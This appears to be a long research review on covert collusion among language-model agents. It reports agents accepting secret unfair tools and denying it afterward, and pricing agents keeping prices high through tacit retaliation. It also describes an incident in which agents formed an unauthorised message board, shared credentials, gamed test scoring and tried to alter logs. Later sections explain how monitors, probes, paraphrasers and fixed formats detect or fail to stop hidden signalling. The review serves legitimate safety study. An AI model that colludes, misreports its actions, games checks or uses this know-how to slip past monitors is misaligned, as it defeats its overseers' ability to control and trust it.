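*Colosseum* gave its agents a private channel. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) let agents decide whether to take one. They used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and make claims about them, which may be bluffs, and the next player can challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river, and can freeze one another for a few turns.

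One player was offered a tool, either a private channel to another player or a strategic hint that only the two of them would see. The player was told that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. If the player accepted, it chose a partner, who could also accept or refuse. There was no penalty for refusing.

Ten of the 12 models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. They accepted much more often when given a neutral description, which still said that the tool was private and exclusive but no longer called it unfair. Qwen then accepted the channel 58 percent of the time and the hint 90 percent. Claude accepted the channel 100 percent of the time and the hint 49 percent.

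Warnings worked on most of the larger models. When the offer raised ethical concerns about using the tool, none of the eight larger models accepted either tool more than 16 percent of the time, but three of the four smallest still accepted more than half the time. Adding a threat of disqualification or lost points reduced those three models' rates to between 33 and 65 percent. But Mixtral 8x7B, which refused every hint when the offer raised only ethical concerns, accepted 52 percent of the time when it also mentioned penalties.

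The goal in the prompt also affected some models. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximize survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100 to 14 percent, but the model still always accepted the channel. The eight models with publicly available weights accepted as often as before.

Most of these models are at least one generation old, so the researchers also tested four newer ones in Liar's Bar. The table shows how often each accepted when the prompt did not mention an observer. Each figure is based on 50 trials.

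| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral | Hint, described as unfair | Hint, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The newer models refused unfair offers more often than most of the older ones, but not consistently. Opus 5 always accepted the unfair channel but never the unfair hint. When the prompt said an outside evaluator could inspect the decision, Opus 5's acceptance of the unfair channel fell to 20 percent, and Sol's acceptance of the unfair hint fell from 68 to 36 percent. Sonnet 5 refused every offer that mentioned an evaluator, even when the prompt said the evaluator could not see its decision.

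Accepting a neutral offer is weaker evidence of a willingness to cheat than accepting one described as unfair. An agent could reasonably have assumed that the tool was allowed, because both games reward players for beating the others, bluffing is part of Liar's Bar, and the offer appeared to come from the game's designer. Some models' acceptance depended on that apparent approval. When the offer no longer mentioned the designer, GPT-4.1 accepted the unfair channel only 52 percent of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B never did. Most of the other models that had accepted it hardly changed.

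Zeng and Rudzicz point out that someone trying to recruit an agent has no reason to call a tool unfair. A test that uses only honest descriptions could therefore overestimate how often agents will refuse.

Agents that accepted the channel used it to collude. In games of Liar's Bar between small models, about 80 percent of the private messages revealed a player's cards, and 74 percent included a promise not to challenge the partner. The colluders' rate of challenging other players' claims fell from 98 to 31 percent, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. They did not need a code because the other players could not see the channel.

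The researchers then tested whether the four newer models would admit to having accepted a tool. In 114 cases where a model had accepted a neutral offer, they asked it to report publicly whether it had done so. They varied whether an observer could check the record and whether an admission carried a points penalty. The models denied accepting the tool in 70 of 228 reports when the observer could see only the public report, and in 2 of 228 when the observer could check the record.

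Sonnet 5 made 50 of the 72 denials, and Opus 5 made none. But Sonnet also denied accepting tools that had been available to every player, so its denials do not show that it was hiding something it considered unfair. The two OpenAI models denied only the secret tools. In both cases, the agents' own reports were less reliable than the stored record.

### High prices without messages

Agents may not need a message channel to collude if they can respond to each other's prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments, begun in December 2023, in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. After each period, each agent saw both prices but only its own sales and profit, and could write plans for itself to use in the next period. The researchers told the agents to maximize long-run profit but did not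 mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the rival was also a language model.

The demand formula in the experiment gives firms an incentive to cooperate. If each unit costs 1 to make, two firms competing in a single period would charge about 1.47 and earn about 22 each. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn 34 from each. If one firm then cut its price to about 1.66, it would earn 41 for one period and leave its rival with 20. By the condition given earlier for repeated auctions, cooperation pays if the discount factor is at least (41 − 34)/(41 − 22), or about 0.4. A firm that values next period's profit at least half as much as this period's therefore has a reason to keep its price high, provided its rival would respond to a cut by competing.

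The GPT-4 agents consistently charged more than the competitive price under both versions of their instructions, each tested in 21 runs. One version repeated that the agent should focus on profit. The other encouraged it to explore and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The profit-focused version led to significantly higher prices, and to total profits close to those of a monopoly.

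High prices alone do not show that the agents were colluding. With the profit-focused instructions, some agents charged more than a monopolist would, which reduces profit and suggests that they were not simply following a well-calculated strategy. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, to include any above-competitive prices that learning algorithms reach without human design. They therefore looked for more specific evidence that the agents expected retaliation.

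The researchers searched 88,419 sentences from the agents' written plans and found 239, fewer than 0.3 percent, that explicitly mentioned a price war. An automated measure of meaning rated 221 of these as closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. The researchers then restarted the runs at various early points and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents set substantially higher prices than they had with their original plans, so concern about price wars can raise prices.

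On average, when one agent cut or raised its price, the other did the same, and the effect faded over several periods. These responses were stronger with the instructions that led to higher prices. Together with the written plans, they suggest that the agents retaliated against price cuts and expected each other to do so.

This resembles the uncoded retaliation in the spectrum auctions, such as T-Mobile's against Cavalier. An agent that lowers its price in response to a rival's cut also punishes the rival and shows it what further cuts would bring. With only two firms and one price each, the rival can easily tell what the punishment is for, so the agents didn't need a code.

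Later experiments suggest that these results extend beyond GPT-4 and this market. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report similar pricing results with GPT-5.2, despite its much greater reasoning ability. They also found similar behavior in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid and bidders can profit by keeping their bids low. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose how much of several goods to supply and divided the market between them. Zeng and Rudzicz also cite a 2025 study by Agrawal and colleagues that found coordination among sellers in simulated auctions.

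Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as examples of companies that have begun to use generative AI for pricing. Their experiments do not show whether these companies' systems raise prices through collusion. Real markets often have more competitors and products than the experiments did, and a company may limit what its pricing agent can do. But if such agents did keep prices high by responding to each other, there might be no message between them for an investigator to find.

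### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

In 2026, agents at OpenAI created their own way of communicating and later used it during an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability internally, with reduced safeguards, so the incident does not show how a customer product would behave. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, but OpenAI also used GPT-5.6 Sol.

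The agents worked on separate tasks in separate environments, but all had access to an internal service that supplied software packages. In its August 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the channel to a training run in May. An agent that could not find a file it needed left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board where agents shared requests, tools, results and login credentials.

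At first the agents wrote their messages as plain text in files. In July, after OpenAI had restricted the service, they put messages in folder names instead. A folder name normally identifies what is in the folder, so these messages were covert signals in the same broad sense as market numbers in a bid. Their wording was not disguised, however, and anyone who looked at the folder names could see them. The agents also developed rules for organizing the board and addressing each other.

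A private code would probably have been less useful here, because the agents needed help from others they had never dealt with, who could respond only if they understood the notes. Unlike Sol in Dineen and colleagues' experiment, these agents had no long history with a single partner.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident at OpenAI's offices for the research groups METR and Redwood Research (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt writes that about 1,200 agents were involved between July 7 and 13. The agents developed a way to cheat on the tests within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

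Many of the agents turned to the board when they were stuck. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to take part when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

Training probably contributed too. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they carried this habit over to places where it had not authorized communication. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, became much more common. The agents may therefore have learned to cooperate this way without a general aim of deceiving people.

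The agents did try to deceive the automated scoring system. Some tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from it. OpenAI reports that the agents described these attempts openly in their written reasoning, and that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors received. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to mislead human reviewers.

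Although the messages were readable, OpenAI took a long time to recognize their importance. An internal team noticed an agent using the board around May 26. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff investigated and linked it to the board but saw no need to stop the test. The service broke down under heavy use on July 4. OpenAI took it offline the next day, repaired it and resumed the tests on July 7. The leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the board or understand its significance.

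Another security alert on July 19 led to a broader investigation. By then Hugging Face had independently discovered the attack and disclosed it publicly. On July 20, OpenAI connected its findings to that attack and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. The alerts that led to these investigations came from the agents' effects on computer systems, not from a monitor reading their messages.

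The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can coordinate against their developer's rules on a large scale without hiding what they write. Neither it nor any other case described here shows steganographic collusion outside an experiment. That does not rule it out, since well-hidden messages would be hard to find and researchers have not looked much. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published through April 2026 and concluded that collusion among agents was severely under-studied. The review left out most industry reports, where evidence from real systems might first appear.

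## What can a monitor learn from a complete log?

The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote readable messages, and OpenAI still took weeks to recognize what was happening. A private code is harder to detect, because a monitor can read every message without learning what the receiver learns. How much a monitor can learn from a log depends on what it does with the messages and what else it has access to.

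| Analysis | What the monitor needs | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Screening one message | The text and the facts it is supposed to report | Open disclosures and unsupported claims |
| Reading a whole interaction | All the messages, plus the private information the sender held or a picture of ordinary behavior | Wording or conduct that varies with a secret or departs from the usual |
| Replaying with something changed | The agents' saved histories and access to the models | Whether the receiver acts on the wording |

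### Screening one message

The monitor in Dineen and colleagues' network-security experiment checked updates one at a time and made mistakes. It approved all 160 of Sol's final updates, including 42 that made the unsupported claim that the logs were already being reviewed or investigated.

A stricter monitor would have caught those but not the code. Without its memory of earlier rounds, the receiver was right on 63 of the 228 updates that kept to the report and did not spell out a connection's name. That is 28 percent, against 25 percent for guessing, so the text alone revealed almost nothing. The monitor was the same model as the receiver and lacked only the receiver's memory of earlier rounds.

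### Reading the whole interaction

A model that is shown a full conversation and asked whether it looks suspicious can still miss covert signals. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) studied agents that had to find partners to collude with by dropping clues in a public discussion. Monitors that could read the entire conversation missed many of these exchanges, and a monitor that reacted to weaker clues would risk flagging legitimate collaboration.

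A monitor can detect covert signaling much better if it has the secret being sent. In the final tests of the first game between Sol agents, the sender wrote 16 updates using four sentences, one for each connection. An analyst who also had the list of malicious connections could run a permutation test, which means shuffling the list many times and counting how often each sentence still went with a single connection. Two connections came up five times each and two came up three times each, so a perfect match would occur about once in 10 million shuffles. In the experiment's scenario, though, only the sender's employer would have the list.

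A monitor without the secret may still be able to learn the code from the receiver's successes. Dineen and colleagues tested this on 30 sentence-selection games in which Sonnet sent messages and Sol received them. They applied a simple rule to the messages, guesses and scores alone, assigning each sentence the meaning that had most often earned the receiver a point. The rule decoded 61.3 percent of the final messages, while Sol decoded 64.7 percent.

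A monitor may need only a short part of the log. In the network-security games, Sol still identified 95.6 percent of the connections when it had only the last eight rounds, and it did as well with 16 rounds as with all 60.

A monitor with a complete log can also decode messages that the receiver could not yet read when they were sent. After the sentence-selection games ended, the researchers matched each sentence with the value the sender had mostly used it for in the final tests. When they applied this mapping to messages from round four, it was 9.7 percentage points more accurate than the receiver had been at the time (95 percent confidence interval 2.3 to 17.7). The advantage came largely from nine games that later reached perfect accuracy, where the sender had apparently settled into a pattern before the receiver learned it. The comparison favors the mapping, which drew on later messages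 and the true values. Still, a monitor that waits for the receiver to do something suspicious may start too late, and someone who obtains old messages may be able to decode them afterward.

The most that any reader could get from a sender's messages is

*V* = (1/*K*) Σ maxₛ *q*(*m*|*s*),

where *K* is the number of equally likely secret values, *q*(*m*|*s*) is the probability that the sender writes message *m* when the value is *s*, and the sum runs over all messages. Suppose a sender uses one sentence for values 0 and 1 and another for values 2 and 3. An ideal reader narrows four values to two and is right half the time, so *V* is 0.5. A newcomer who guesses is right a quarter of the time. The receiver's accuracy therefore shows how much leaked to that receiver, while *V* shows how much the messages contain.

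A monitor often has no known secret to compare with the messages, so it has to rely on knowledge of ordinary behavior. In Zeng and Rudzicz's card games, the colluders' sudden reluctance to challenge claims stood out only because the researchers had a record of the same two players' first 19 games, before they had a private channel. Nakamura and colleagues used teams without a private channel as the baseline, since those teams had the same starting setups and task instructions. Operators of real agents will seldom have such a closely matched comparison.

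*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for platforms where several companies' agents interact and no company can look inside another's models. Suppose suppliers' agents submit bids and some of them have secretly agreed on who will win. The detector would estimate, over many runs, how many bits of information an agent's outputs reveal about the winner (their mutual information). It would then shuffle the agents' identities to see how much of the pattern could arise by chance. It would also use timing and tool use as evidence, and set its alarm threshold using runs known to be honest. Its detection rate is unknown because Ghanem has published no measured results.

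Dependence can also have an innocent cause, since a bidder with low costs will write different bids and win more often. An analysis that finds nothing may be faulty. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a statistical study of a real case of collusion among agents, reports that every unexplained zero in its results was caused by a bug in its own software.

### Replaying with something changed

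Reading the log can show that the wording correlates with the secret. To find out whether the receiver uses the wording, the monitor has to change something and see how the receiver responds. For the ten games between Sol agents, Dineen and colleagues repeated the receiver's final decisions under several conditions.

| What the receiver got | Correct connection identified |
|---|---|
| The original update and its own history | 98.8% |
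| The original update and no history | 26.2% |
| A standard reply, the same for every connection, and its own history | 27.5% |
| An update written for another connection, and its own history | None of 160; it chose the other connection every time |

Each change rules out a different explanation. If the updates had stated the answer openly, the receiver would not have needed its history. If the receiver had been predicting the next malicious connection from earlier ones, or using hints from the public report, the standard reply would have made no difference. The swapped updates show that the particular wording determined the receiver's choice.

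The same tests can reveal a weaker code. In the sentence-selection games with Sonnet as sender, the researchers changed the sentence in 581 tests. The receiver gave the new sentence's value 74.0 percent of the time and the actual value 7.9 percent of the time. When given the history of another game, it was right only 33.2 percent of the time, so most of what it had learned was specific to its own partner.

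Accuracy also depended on the sender's experience. In sentence-selection games between Sol agents, accuracy fell from 95 to 39 percent when the researchers cleared the sender's history throughout, and to 25 percent when they cleared the receiver's instead.

These tests are good evidence that information flowed from sender to receiver, but they do not show that the sender meant to leak it, because they change only what the receiver sees and remembers. A sender that merely repeated whatever actions had scored well would pass every test in the table.

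A failed test also doesn't show that the sender hid no message. Luna's receiver was correct about 21 percent of the time whether it was given the original updates, the standard reply or no history. Luna's updates may have contained no hidden message, or they may have contained a pattern that this receiver had not worked out.

### How useful is a message, and to whom?

Anwar and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a general measure. They call it decision-theoretic because it examines how a message changes agents' decisions, not whether the message looks unusual. The monitor picks a task with known correct answers and gives it to the intended receiver and to a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. Each attempts the task with and without the message.

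Let *U* be the best average score an agent can achieve. The usefulness of the message to that agent is

*I* = *U*(with the message) − *U*(without it),

and the steganographic gap is the difference between the receiver and the sentinel, *I*ᵣ − *I*ₒ. Dividing the gap by *I*ᵣ gives the 0-to-1 measure described earlier.

In one version of the coin-flip task, the receiver used four codewords and the sentinel knew two of them. Seeing the reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the sentinel's by 37. The gap was 15 points, or 0.29 of the receiver's gain. The same measure also applies to the games between Sol agents if the receiver that had lost its history is treated as the sentinel. Compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing, the updates raised the receiver's accuracy by 73.8 points and the sentinel's by 1.2. The gap is 72.6 points, or about 0.98 of the receiver's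 gain.

This approach does not require knowing what harmless text looks like. It could even expose a message that matches ordinary behavior perfectly, which, by Cachin's bound, a warden who looks only at the message cannot detect. But it works only if the hidden content helps the receiver do something.

The researchers tested the measure on reasoning they had disguised themselves. As they enciphered a larger share of the words with a simple cipher before showing the text to the sentinel, the gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on between 2,000 and 6,000 examples of enciphered reasoning about programs with a secret trigger. With more training, the model's advantage in finding the trigger grew. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because they behaved more like the receiver, so the most capable model is not always the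 best auditor.

What a monitor finds depends on the task it picks. The simple cipher left numbers unchanged, so on math problems the sentinel could still find the answer and the gap stayed near zero. A monitor that checked only those answers would have found nothing hidden, but the gap grew sharply when the task was to tell whether the same text contained a remark about being tested.

Anwar and colleagues also set out what the method assumes:

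- The monitor can intercept a message and show it to both agents.
- It can test their responses without real-world consequences.
- The hidden information makes a difference during the test, not weeks later.

A receiver that suspects a test could hide its advantage over the sentinel by performing badly on purpose. Poor prompts could also hide this advantage by making the receiver perform worse. If they make the sentinel perform worse instead, they create a gap between the two even when there is no hidden message.

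A sentinel that is weaker than the receiver also produces a gap, so a positive result does not prove that anyone hid anything. The gap can also be too low. In the cipher experiment, it was negative because a smaller sentinel had more to learn from lightly disguised text and so benefited from it more than the receiver did. The researchers suggest comparing several sentinels, because a gap that persists with very capable ones is stronger evidence of a code.

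### Looking inside the models

A company that runs the models itself can also examine their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. It can do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognize a pattern in the activations.

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on committees of four agents, two of which were told to collude, and then tested the probes on other tasks. In one, a blackjack player counted cards and signaled the count to a partner through ordinary table talk. The best method for each of four models ranked a colluding run above an honest one in 99 to 100 percent of comparisons. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples of collusion from the committees, caught 11 of the 20 colluding runs.

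The probes did less well on tasks such as sabotaging a code review or slanting the news. With a threshold that allowed 1 percent false alarms, the best method caught 38 percent of the collusion. That false-alarm rate is uncertain because these tasks included only 36 honest runs and the blackjack task only 20, so few that a 1 percent limit allowed no false alarms in either sample.

In these tests, only the colluders had instructions to collude, so a probe could score well just by recognizing that an agent had received the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, checked this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. Their committees of three to eight agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. One detector that Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt, AcMAS, raises an alarm when an agent's activations differ from those of normal agents.

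| Agents | Share flagged by the detector |
|---|---|
| Told to collude, and did | 88% |
| Told to collude, but refused | 85% |
| Told to coordinate honestly in private | 76% |
| No special instruction | 19% |

A probe built with Rose and colleagues' method did no better. It ranked colluders above refusers 46 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples. It caught 86 percent of attempts with a 1 percent false-alarm rate and separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But when they deleted the instruction and the private messages from the text the model was processing, the probe ranked a colluder above a refuser only 61 percent of the time, so it had relied mostly on the prompt. Another probe was trained on agents that had all received the same prompt and could choose whether to join. After the same deletion,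 it ranked a colluder above a refuser 73 percent of the time, so the activations contain some trace of the decision. It was still a weak alarm, catching 45 percent of attempts with a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

A probe that detects what is in the prompt can still be useful when the monitor cannot see the prompt, for instance if an attacker has slipped an instruction into an agent's input. It can also detect things that no transcript contains. In 57 percent of the attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the group's preferred option before the vote. A program given every agent's public position in every round caught 5 percent of all attempts at a 1 percent false alarm rate, but none of these silent ones. The probe trained with refusers caught 77 percent of the silent attempts. Most silent attempts failed, though, so silence often meant that the colluders had achieved little.

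False-alarm rates also changed with the setting. A threshold that gave 1 percent false alarms on committee votes gave 2.5 percent on code reviews, and a threshold set on code reviews gave 4.0 percent on committee votes. When the researchers told all the agents that a monitor was watching and told the colluders to evade it, detection fell from 87 to 55 percent at the same threshold. When they trained the goal of colluding into the model, so that no prompt mentioned it, the probe flagged every colluding run but also 21 to 28 percent of the honest ones.

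It is less clear whether probes can detect collusion that nobody requested. Rose and colleagues studied pairs of agents that judged each other's work, but a software bug kept the agents from sending enough of it for a proper check. Some approved it anyway. Only 2 of 229 such rounds had any mention of coordination in the transcript, and probes trained on instructed collusion worked only partly. Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to other conversations, in which agents had colluded openly without instructions. It did no better than guessing, while a simple classifier based on word counts ranked the colluding conversation above a non-colluding one 89 percent of the time.

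### How many alerts would be real?

Covert exchanges may be very rare, in which case most of a monitor's alerts could be false even with detection rates like these. Suppose 1 exchange in 10,000 is covert, and a monitor flags 90 percent of covert exchanges and 1 percent of honest ones. Out of a million exchanges, 100 are covert and 999,900 are honest, so the monitor flags 90 covert exchanges and about 9,999 honest ones. Only about 0.9 percent of its alerts are real.

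In general, if a share *p* of exchanges is covert, the monitor catches a share *d* of them, and it raises false alarms on a share *f* of the rest, the proportion of real alerts is

*pd*/(*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table applies this to the two probes that Mohsin and Rahman trained, again with 1 covert exchange in 10,000.

| Probe | Attempts caught | False-alarm rate | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
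| Trained with refusers | 86% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Trained with refusers | 70% | 0.1% | 6.5% |
| Trained on free choices | 45% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Trained on free choices | 24% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

In the experiment itself, 98 percent of the first detector's alerts were real. There were 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 honest runs, and it raised about 860 real alerts and 19 false ones. Only the share of runs with attempted collusion differs between the two cases.

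When 1 in 10,000 exchanges is covert, a monitor that catches 90 percent of them must raise at most about one false alarm per 11,000 honest exchanges for half its alerts to be real. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 30,000 honest test cases with no false alarms, but Mohsin and Rahman's largest set had 3,894.

The share of a monitor's alerts that are correct depends on how common covert exchanges are, and nobody knows how common they are between real agents. If 1 exchange in 100 were covert, 48 percent of the first monitor's alerts would be correct. A monitor's alerts are therefore much more informative when it examines agents already under suspicion for some other reason.

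A second check can provide that reason. If another test with the same error rates examined all 10,089 alerts, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real ones and about 100 of the false ones, so 45 percent of the remaining alerts would be real. This works only if the two tests err independently. Two probes that both react to an instruction to collude would flag the same models that refused it. Replaying the exchange with a swapped message would instead test whether the wording had influenced the receiver.

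## Does rewriting or restricting messages close the channel?

An operator does not have to detect a covert signal to disrupt it. There are four main ways to do so:

- Paraphrasing replaces the sender's wording before delivery.
- A fixed format limits what the sender can write.
- Limits on memory or feedback make it harder for agents to learn a code.
- Information-flow control tracks who may see each piece of data. It can keep the secret from the sender or the message from the receiver.

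### Rewriting codes designed in advance

Paraphrasing is meant to change a message's exact wording but not its meaning. In an early test, described in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), Roger and Greenblatt hid random strings of bits in answers to general questions and math problems. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the answers, then used a decoder to try to recover the bits. Some of the six hiding methods could put several bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, almost none of the methods conveyed more than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

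The hiding methods could use custom programs and extra calls to language models, so they were probably stronger than anything a model of the time could have done alone. But the 3-bit limit also depended on the rewriter seeing the question and keeping only what was relevant to answering it, and on a separate check that penalized suspicious answers.

The researchers mainly wanted to prevent hidden reasoning, which needs many bits. A limit of 3 bits per kilobyte is less reassuring for short secrets, because a sender could still identify one of four network connections in about 670 characters, or roughly 110 words.

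Roger and Greenblatt argued that the rewriter should be a weaker model than the writer, because a model that could decode the hidden message might preserve it. But a weaker model may be unable to change specialized text without introducing errors. In a computer program, for example, it may be unable to determine whether two steps can be swapped and so leave them in place, in which case a message hidden in their order could survive.

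Rewriting barely affected the quality of the math answers, but it lowered scores on the general questions by about 8 percent. Using GPT-3.5-Turbo to rewrite GPT-4's answers would have added about 5 percent to the price and 50 percent to the delay. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), rewording a model's reasoning can moderately reduce its performance, but Anthropic's results for its Mythos model suggest that training makes current models robust to some kinds of rewording.

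### What a faithful rewriter has to keep

A rewriter that preserves a message's meaning also preserves any signal in the sender's choice of what to say. Motwani and colleagues proved that under ideal paraphrasing, a hidden channel can carry no more information than the messages' semantic entropy, the uncertainty, in bits, about what a message will mean. If an agent could truthfully report any one of four equally suitable facts, the limit would be 2 bits per report.

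The rewriter could also change a message's meaning, but this might interfere with the agents' work. Motwani and colleagues consider an agent whose order of tasks depends on outside events. A rewriter that cannot see those events cannot determine whether the order is necessary or carries a hidden message. If it changes the order anyway, the agents may end up with different accounts of what happened.

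Agents can also adapt to a rewriter. Dineen and colleagues did not optimize their own agents against paraphrasing, but they cite Mathew and colleagues' experiment as evidence that hidden messages can survive it when models are optimized that way.

### Rewriting before and after a code forms

Dineen and colleagues first tested rewriting on the ten incident games in which pairs of Sol agents had already formed a code. Another Sol agent, which saw only the public report and the message, rewrote the final updates. The researchers then ran three new games with rewriting from the first exchange and compared each with a game that had the same sequence of malicious connections but no rewriting.

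| Games | Final accuracy without rewriting | Final accuracy with rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Ten games, rewritten after the code had formed | 98.8% | 45% |
| New pair 1, rewritten from the start | 100% | 75% |
| New pair 2, rewritten from the start | 100% | 87.5% |
| New pair 3, rewritten from the start | 100% | 87.5% |

Correct answers in the ten games fell from 158 to 72 out of 160. Assuming evenly spread errors, each update carried about 0.14 bits by the earlier formula, down from 1.89.

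The rewriter sometimes changed the facts too. In 45 of the 160 rewrites, it described logs as under active review when the original had said they were available or awaiting review, which could have misled a real customer. The researchers judged that in only 28 cases the report supported the original message and the rewrite preserved its facts. In those cases, correct answers fell from 28 to 12 after rewriting, so the new wording disrupted the code even when the facts stayed the same.

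The three new pairs did worse than their counterparts after 20 rounds, but all had formed a code by round 60. Nobody had told the agents about the rewriter. The sender's history kept its original wording, while the receiver was shown only the rewritten version and kept that in its history. The receivers still needed their history. Without it, they got 2, 0 and 6 of the 16 final answers right, compared with 12, 14 and 14 with it.

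A rewriter stops a code only if it makes messages with different hidden meanings indistinguishable. If two wordings usually lead to different rewrites, the receiver can learn what the rewrites mean. The sender can see which connection the receiver blocks, so it can learn which wordings work. In these three games, the rewriter mistakenly added 74 claims that the logs were under active review. If some of the sender's wordings triggered this mistake more often than others, the added claim could itself have become a signal.

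Three pairs are too few to show how often agents would overcome a rewriter, and the difference between 75 and 87.5 percent is only two answers. Only 10 of the 48 final rewrites both started from an original that the report supported and kept its facts. The receivers got 9 of those 10 right, but they also got 6 right when shown a standard reply with no signal, so this small subset is weak evidence.

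Still, the three pairs got more information through than Roger and Greenblatt's result might suggest. Their accuracy corresponds to about 0.8 to 1.3 bits per update, or roughly 7 to 11 bits per kilobyte for a sentence of about 110 characters. In the 2023 tests, the codes were fixed in advance and the rewriter was usually a weaker model. Here, the agents could learn with the rewriter in place, and the rewriter was another copy of the same model. A weaker rewriter might have done better, but the researchers did not test one.

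### Rewriting to expose a message

A rewriter can also be trained to make hidden content readable instead of removing it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite the coin-flip reasoning that contained codewords. They rewarded it for reducing the original model's advantage over an outsider and penalized it for changing the original model's answers. The rewritten text gave the outsider much more information, while the original model did about as well as before. A rewriter trained without the reward had no such effect.

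This preserves useful reasoning, but the rewriter needs a task for measuring the outsider's progress. In the incident games, the rewriter would probably also need the agents' history, since the wording alone revealed almost nothing.

Developers can also use rewriting to test for hidden messages. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic trains some copies of a base model on another model's original reasoning and others on a paraphrased version. If the copies trained on the original perform better, its wording may have contained hidden information, or the rewriter may have removed a legitimate step. Finding no difference does not rule out a hidden message, because the rewriter may have preserved it or the new copies may have failed to learn the code.

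### Fixed formats

A fixed format closes the channel only if it leaves the sender no choice. In the incident games, the receiver learned nothing from a standard reply used for every connection, but in the sentence-selection game, the sender could form a code by choosing among just four harmless sentences.

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed message format for agents that deal with outside companies. When a travel company's agent writes to a user's assistant, a language model converts the message into fields such as room type, star rating and price. An ordinary program then deletes anything the format does not allow and replaces names with labels such as "hotel_1." A second filter makes the user's personal data less specific before the assistant sees it, for example by replacing a home address with "the Paris area."

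The researchers tested 864 attacks in travel, real estate and insurance. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the success rate fell from 84 to 10 percent for attempts to extract private data and from 60 to 3 percent for attempts to manipulate the assistant. The quality of the completed tasks stayed the same or improved.

These attacks did not include hidden codes between cooperating agents, which could survive in the permitted fields. If the operator can check a hotel's star rating against a public listing, the sender has no freedom to vary it. But a price the sender sets could carry a message, as typed bids did in the spectrum auctions. Limiting prices to a short list would reduce this freedom, as click-box bidding did, but would not eliminate it.

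Formats that stop agents from giving each other harmful instructions may therefore still allow covert signals. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes letting only simple data, such as whole numbers and true-or-false values, pass from an agent that reads untrusted text to one that can take action. This is meant to prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. A whole number cannot contain such an instruction, but agents that share a codebook can use one to refer to any entry in it.

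Fixed formats are practical for narrow tasks such as booking a hotel. Abdelnabi and colleagues say fixed formats cannot work for general-purpose applications, such as a search engine that uses a language model, because the model has to read ordinary text. A security company could probably use a form for routine incident updates, but an unexpected problem might not fit any of the form's fields.

### Limits on memory and feedback

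Shortening an agent's memory does little to disrupt a code that already exists. When the receiver in the incident games could remember only the last eight rounds, it still identified about 96 percent of connections, whether Sol or Terra was the sender. Each connection has about a 90 percent chance of appearing in eight rounds, so the receiver usually had an example of the wording for it.

Removing memory from the start is more effective. In Dineen and colleagues' sentence-selection games, with Sonnet as sender and Sol as receiver, pairs reached 49 percent accuracy when both agents remembered earlier rounds but stayed at about 25 percent when either agent had no memory. The researchers did not test whether agents with short memories could form a code.

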